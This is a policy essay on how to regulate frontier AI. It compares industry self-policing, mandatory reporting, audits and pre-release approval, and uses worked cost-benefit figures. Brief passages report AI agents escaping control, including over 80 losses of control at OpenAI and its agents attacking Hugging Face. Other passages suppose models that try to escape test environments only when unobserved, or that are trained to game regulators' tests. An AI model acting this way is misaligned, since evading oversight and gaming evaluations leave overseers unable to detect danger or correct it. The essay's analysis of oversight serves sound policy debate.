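The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation in favour of what the president called "tremendous self-policing", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The case for self-policing is that companies know their own models best and a disaster could ruin them. Under the White House Accord of September 2026, a board committee is supposed to make each company fix the problems its outside auditors find. Its terms go further than SB 53, which requires no audit, but nobody can enforce them, and Trump called the accord only "morally binding".

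Existing law is supposed to deal with companies that police themselves badly. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. The law firm Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel documents and testimony from executives. California's experience supports this approach, since state investigators used ordinary legal powers to learn of more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI.

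Ferguson also worries that new rules protect the companies already in the lead. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and an antitrust waiver so that rivals could coordinate the slowdown. Days later, Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Compliance can favour large companies because much of its cost is fixed. If reporting cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales but 0.02% for one with $25 billion.

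Ferguson was giving a personal opinion about that combination of requests, and he didn't mention reporting duties. SB 53's heavier duties also don't apply to companies with revenue of $500 million or less. A protected elite looks like a distant problem, given that Ferguson had in August called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

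The administration has opposed at least one reporting bill. Utah's HB 286 would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). On 12 February 2026, the White House sent the state a one-page memo saying it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The memo gave no legal justification, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). The bill also covered child protection plans and gave whistleblowers a right to sue, so the White House may have objected to something other than the reporting requirements. But its position fits Trump's executive order of December 2025, which says AI companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", as quoted in KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill*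 (2026).

The bill did not become law, though accounts differ on where in the legislature it stalled. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back. Gehrke (2026) reported in *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* that Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, also wants mandatory safety reports, while Trump calls concerns about AI a "HOAX".

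The main problem with self-policing is the companies' record. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises within two years. Former FTC chair Lina Khan calls self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

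Ferguson says the FTC's work on AI has focused on companies whose marketing promises more than their products deliver. An enforcer with that focus has very little to check when a company publishes nothing about its models' dangerous capabilities. People who prefer to rely on existing law therefore have their own reason to want mandatory disclosure, because companies can be punished under existing law if their disclosures are false.

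### Standards that nobody knows how to write

A binding safety standard needs a test that can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. "The tests don't exist yet", according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that supports the FRONTIER Act's private verifiers. It adds that testers can learn a lot by attacking a model but can't say when they have tested enough to call it safe. If that's right, an official who had to approve or refuse a model today would partly be guessing.

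Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit worried about human extinction, wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. But even he concedes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that benchmark results are hard to translate into a level of risk. He also cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a legislature correctly worked out how much computing power a dangerous model takes and banned training above that amount. Developers could build the same model with a tenth of that computing power after about two years at the slower rate, or about seven months at the faster rate.

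Reporting requirements may also be easier to pass than stronger rules. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, named disclosure, transparency and outside audits as ideas that both large developers and safety advocates already support, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Support for stronger rules comes and goes. CSIS notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, and that the politics have changed dramatically since. A legislature that waits for the ideal law may therefore pass none.

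This is a good argument against writing pass marks into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring a company to act on a danger it has already found. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that SB 53 doesn't require any mitigation even if a company identifies a substantial catastrophic risk from a model that customers are using. A duty to respond would not need an official test, because the company's own finding would trigger it.

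Letting companies set their own standards also involves guesswork about how much help with a biological weapon is too much. Under a reporting law, the developer sets that limit, and it earns more money if it guesses leniently.

### When nobody checks and nobody can stop a release

Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in its 2025 memo on SB 53 that the act lets a company commit to doing almost nothing, gives nobody a systematic way to check even that commitment, and has no emergency response. The memo quotes the study that Governor Newsom commissioned on frontier AI: "Transparency alone is insufficient". The study's example was the tobacco industry, which distorted public understanding of smoking despite the evidence. California's lawmakers already had the study when they removed independent audits from the bill.

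Fines can be a weak incentive to be honest. Suppose a company hides a bad test result to avoid delaying a model that earns $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation, so if the state has a 20% chance of finding out, the expected fine is at most $200,000, which the model earns in three and a half hours. An audit that raised the chance of discovery to 80% would raise the expected fine to at most $800,000, or 14 hours of sales. Even if the company were sure to be fined $1 million, it would lose less than a day of sales, so on these invented figures auditors would deter it mainly by exposing it to angry customers and lawsuits.

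A company could also report honestly and still mislead its readers. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay about the FRONTIER Act on the forum LessWrong, describes two possible outcomes when a developer tries to stop its models from escaping their test environments. The models may learn not to try, or they may learn to try only when nobody is watching. The number of incident reports would fall either way. Nat Purser, whose organisation supports mandatory audits, told AP that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful.

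Barnett's argument is strongest on timing, because even accurate reports may arrive too late. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a few can run it afterwards. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte. A thief could copy that much data in a little over two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, while New York gives a company 72 hours to report an incident. Deleting the original would not help, since nobody can reliably prove that every copy of a model is gone. Barnett wants governments to be able to prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, because stopping their release may not be enough.

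He does not reject transparency. He recommends mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and stockpiles of chips, so that governments know when to act. Sponsors of the late-2026 bills likewise want both reporting and the power to respond. Representative Sara Jacobs argued that "No industry gets to police itself" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), which announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Representative Ted Lieu, who sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act, wants the government to have "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models, according to his office's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a business group, also called in November for government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

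The argument from irreversibility applies to only some harms. If criminals use a hosted model to write better scam e-mails, its developer can tighten the filters the next day, and a public report may be enough to make the developer do so. People disagree about how much of the danger from AI comes from irreversible harms.

### When is approval worth the delay?

A rough formula helps to separate the disagreements. Suppose that under a reporting duty each release has a probability p of causing a harm H. Requiring approval would prevent an extra share d of those harms but would delay every release, at a cost of D to society. Approval does better than reporting if

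p × H × d > D

If a harm would cost $1 trillion, an authority would prevent half of the cases that reporting would miss (d = 0.5), and delay would cost $1 billion per release, then approval is worthwhile when p is above 0.2%, or one release in 500. These numbers are invented, and changing one of them can reverse the answer.

| Change to the example | Break-even p |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% (1 in 500) |
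| Approval prevents only a tenth of the cases | 1% |
| Delay costs $38 million, the lost sales from a four-week review in an earlier example | 0.0076% (about 1 in 13,000) |
| The harm is $100 trillion | 0.002% (1 in 50,000) |
| The harm is $10 billion | 20% |
| The harm is $1 billion, SB 53's threshold for property losses | Approval never pays |

The last row matters for how lawmakers define catastrophe. The delay is so expensive that requiring approval for every release makes sense only if disasters much larger than a $1 billion loss are plausible.

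A break-even risk of 0.2% per release is also higher than it sounds. If the industry made 30 frontier releases a year, it would mean a 6% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster every year and a 45% chance within ten years (1 − 0.998³⁰⁰). Someone who thinks the real risk is far lower should, on these numbers, prefer reporting.

But a person can think disaster unlikely and still favour approval. Suppose she is 90% confident that p is only 0.01% and gives a 10% chance to the pessimists' figure of 3%. Her average is

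0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.31%

which is above the break-even, even though she thinks the optimists are nine times as likely to be right. If a few years of reports could tell her which figure is correct, she might prefer to wait for them, provided that the first disaster didn't come before the answer.

The formula leaves out several considerations. It covers only harm after release, and an approval rule that begins at release would do nothing about an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which happened during testing. It counts a dollar of harm to strangers the same as a dollar of lost sales, although the strangers never agreed to the risk. H has no sensible value for human extinction. Delay can also cause harm when a model would have helped defenders find and fix security flaws, or when a foreign competitor uses the time to catch up. Officials may abuse their power to refuse, as critics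 of the June 2026 restrictions fear, or refuse newcomers more readily than established companies.

The value of p would also differ between the two rules. A company that needs approval may build safer models to get it. It may also train them to do well on the authority's tests, which would raise the approval rate without reducing the danger.

### What people actually disagree about

**The size and likelihood of the harm.** AP reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Spread evenly over 300 releases, that is about 0.1% each. This is half the break-even probability for a harm of $1 trillion and nearly 50 times that for a harm of $100 trillion. Some of the outcomes he fears may happen whatever the approval process. Someone who considers such fears a hoax sees no benefit to weigh against the cost of delay. Reports can narrow this disagreement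 only slowly, because the disasters have not happened.

**Whether officials can judge models.** Someone who thinks an authority would prevent just 1% of the harms needs a p above 10% before requiring approval is worthwhile. Americans for Responsible Innovation is more hopeful and wants the government to supply the first independent checks, because a private market for them doesn't exist yet. The Washington Examiner piece argues for private verifiers on the grounds that the science of testing has to develop fast. Part of this dispute is about time and money. Britain's AI Security Institute could not finish its tests of Astra in the time it had, so an authority that took longer would probably catch more dangers but cause longer delays.

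**Whether competition overrides warnings.** Ferguson cites near-weekly model releases as a sign of healthy competition. Critics of reporting worry that a developer under such pressure will publish a warning and release the model anyway. Fiefia told Utah's House that a company had released a chatbot two weeks early to beat a competitor, without following its own safety protocols, and that a teenager who used the chatbot had died. His account is an allegation, and it concerns a different danger from those in SB 53, but it illustrates the critics' concern. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after a security incident, which is evidence that developers sometimes act on warnings despite competition, at least briefly.

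A reporting duty is a much safer first step if stronger rules can follow within months. Congress has not moved that fast. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft on 4 June 2026 and split it into 11 bills. By mid-September, committees had advanced some of the package, but none of it had reached the House floor, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow", according to Saxena.

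The November elections only partly help supporters of stronger rules. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto by Trump takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, a bill backed by every Democrat would still need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

States may act faster, unless Congress stops them. Fiefia objected to a proposed three-year limit on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for small businesses. Both may be right, but the costs of inconsistent rules are easier to reverse than a catastrophe that a state could have prevented.

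The executive branch can move much faster than a legislature. In June 2026, it used export controls to suspend Anthropic's models without a new statute. This weakens the claim that only a licensing law could stop a dangerous release in time. However, companies and courts can't rely on an improvised power with no published standard.

Barnett adds that escalation may get harder the longer a government waits, because people and businesses will come to depend on AI and the companies will have more money for lobbying. For now, public opinion leans in favor of escalation. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast".

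### Reporting now, with stronger powers in reserve

A legislature can require reports from all frontier developers and let officials intervene when they make a finding defined in the statute, without requiring approval for every model. The FRONTIER Act backs up its reporting duties with emergency orders against models that present an imminent catastrophic risk, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* explains.

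Other bills use different triggers. Under Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when AI systems *cause* certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring. The Senate bill S. 2938, as Congress.wiki reproduces it, would create a testing programme first, and the government would then recommend standards or licensing requirements based on the results. Testing first would answer the complaint that standards are guesses, but Congress would still have to pass another law to put the recommendations into force.

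A good trigger saves most of the cost of approval. Return to the example with a $1 trillion harm, and suppose that a trigger sends only suspicious models to the authority. It catches half of the dangerous ones in time and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. The authority again prevents half of the harms it gets to examine, so the trigger prevents a quarter of all harms, compared with half if every model needed approval. Universal approval would prevent an extra p × $250 billion of harm per release, at an extra cost in delay of about $0.95 billion. It is worth the difference only if

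p > 0.95 ÷ 250 ≈ 0.4%

which is twice the previous break-even. If the trigger caught 90% of dangerous models in time, the figure would rise to about 1.9%. If it caught only 10%, the figure would drop back to 0.2%, and the trigger would have achieved almost nothing.

This approach therefore depends on the trigger working in time, and the events of summer 2026 are discouraging. OpenAI needed nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to discover that its own agents were responsible. If it had then taken the full 72 hours New York allows for reporting, and an official had needed two days to issue an order, the order would have come 14 days after the attack began. An order that late might limit a slow campaign of intrusions, but it would not stop somebody who needed two hours to copy a model's weights. Powers that begin only after a catastrophic incident, like the one in the Kill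 Switch Act, can at best prevent later incidents.

A test result could provide an earlier trigger. OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, the company's highest danger level, and released it on 3 September. If a statute had made the company wait for an outside check of its safeguards once it suspected a model had reached that level, the authority would have had 27 days for the check without delaying the release. But a company could avoid such a trigger by setting its threshold high or testing less thoroughly, so the law would have to let someone else set the threshold and run some of the tests.

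Barnett doubts that any trigger can be early enough, because nobody knows before training which capabilities a model will have, or how to recognise the last safe moment to act. He recommends acting before the evidence is clear. That would require a large sacrifice if it meant halting development, but a much smaller one for his more modest proposals, such as tracking where advanced chips are. A government with this information could restrict training later, but without it may be unable to enforce a restriction even if the law allows one.

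Even a well-timed finding has no effect if an official ignores it. The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary decide whether to issue an order, and the secretary might hesitate to suspend a popular product on uncertain evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants clear standards so that the consequences don't depend on political whims. Lawmakers could go further by making a pause start automatically and end only when an official publishes reasons for lifting it. The rule would then work like a licence for any model that triggered it.
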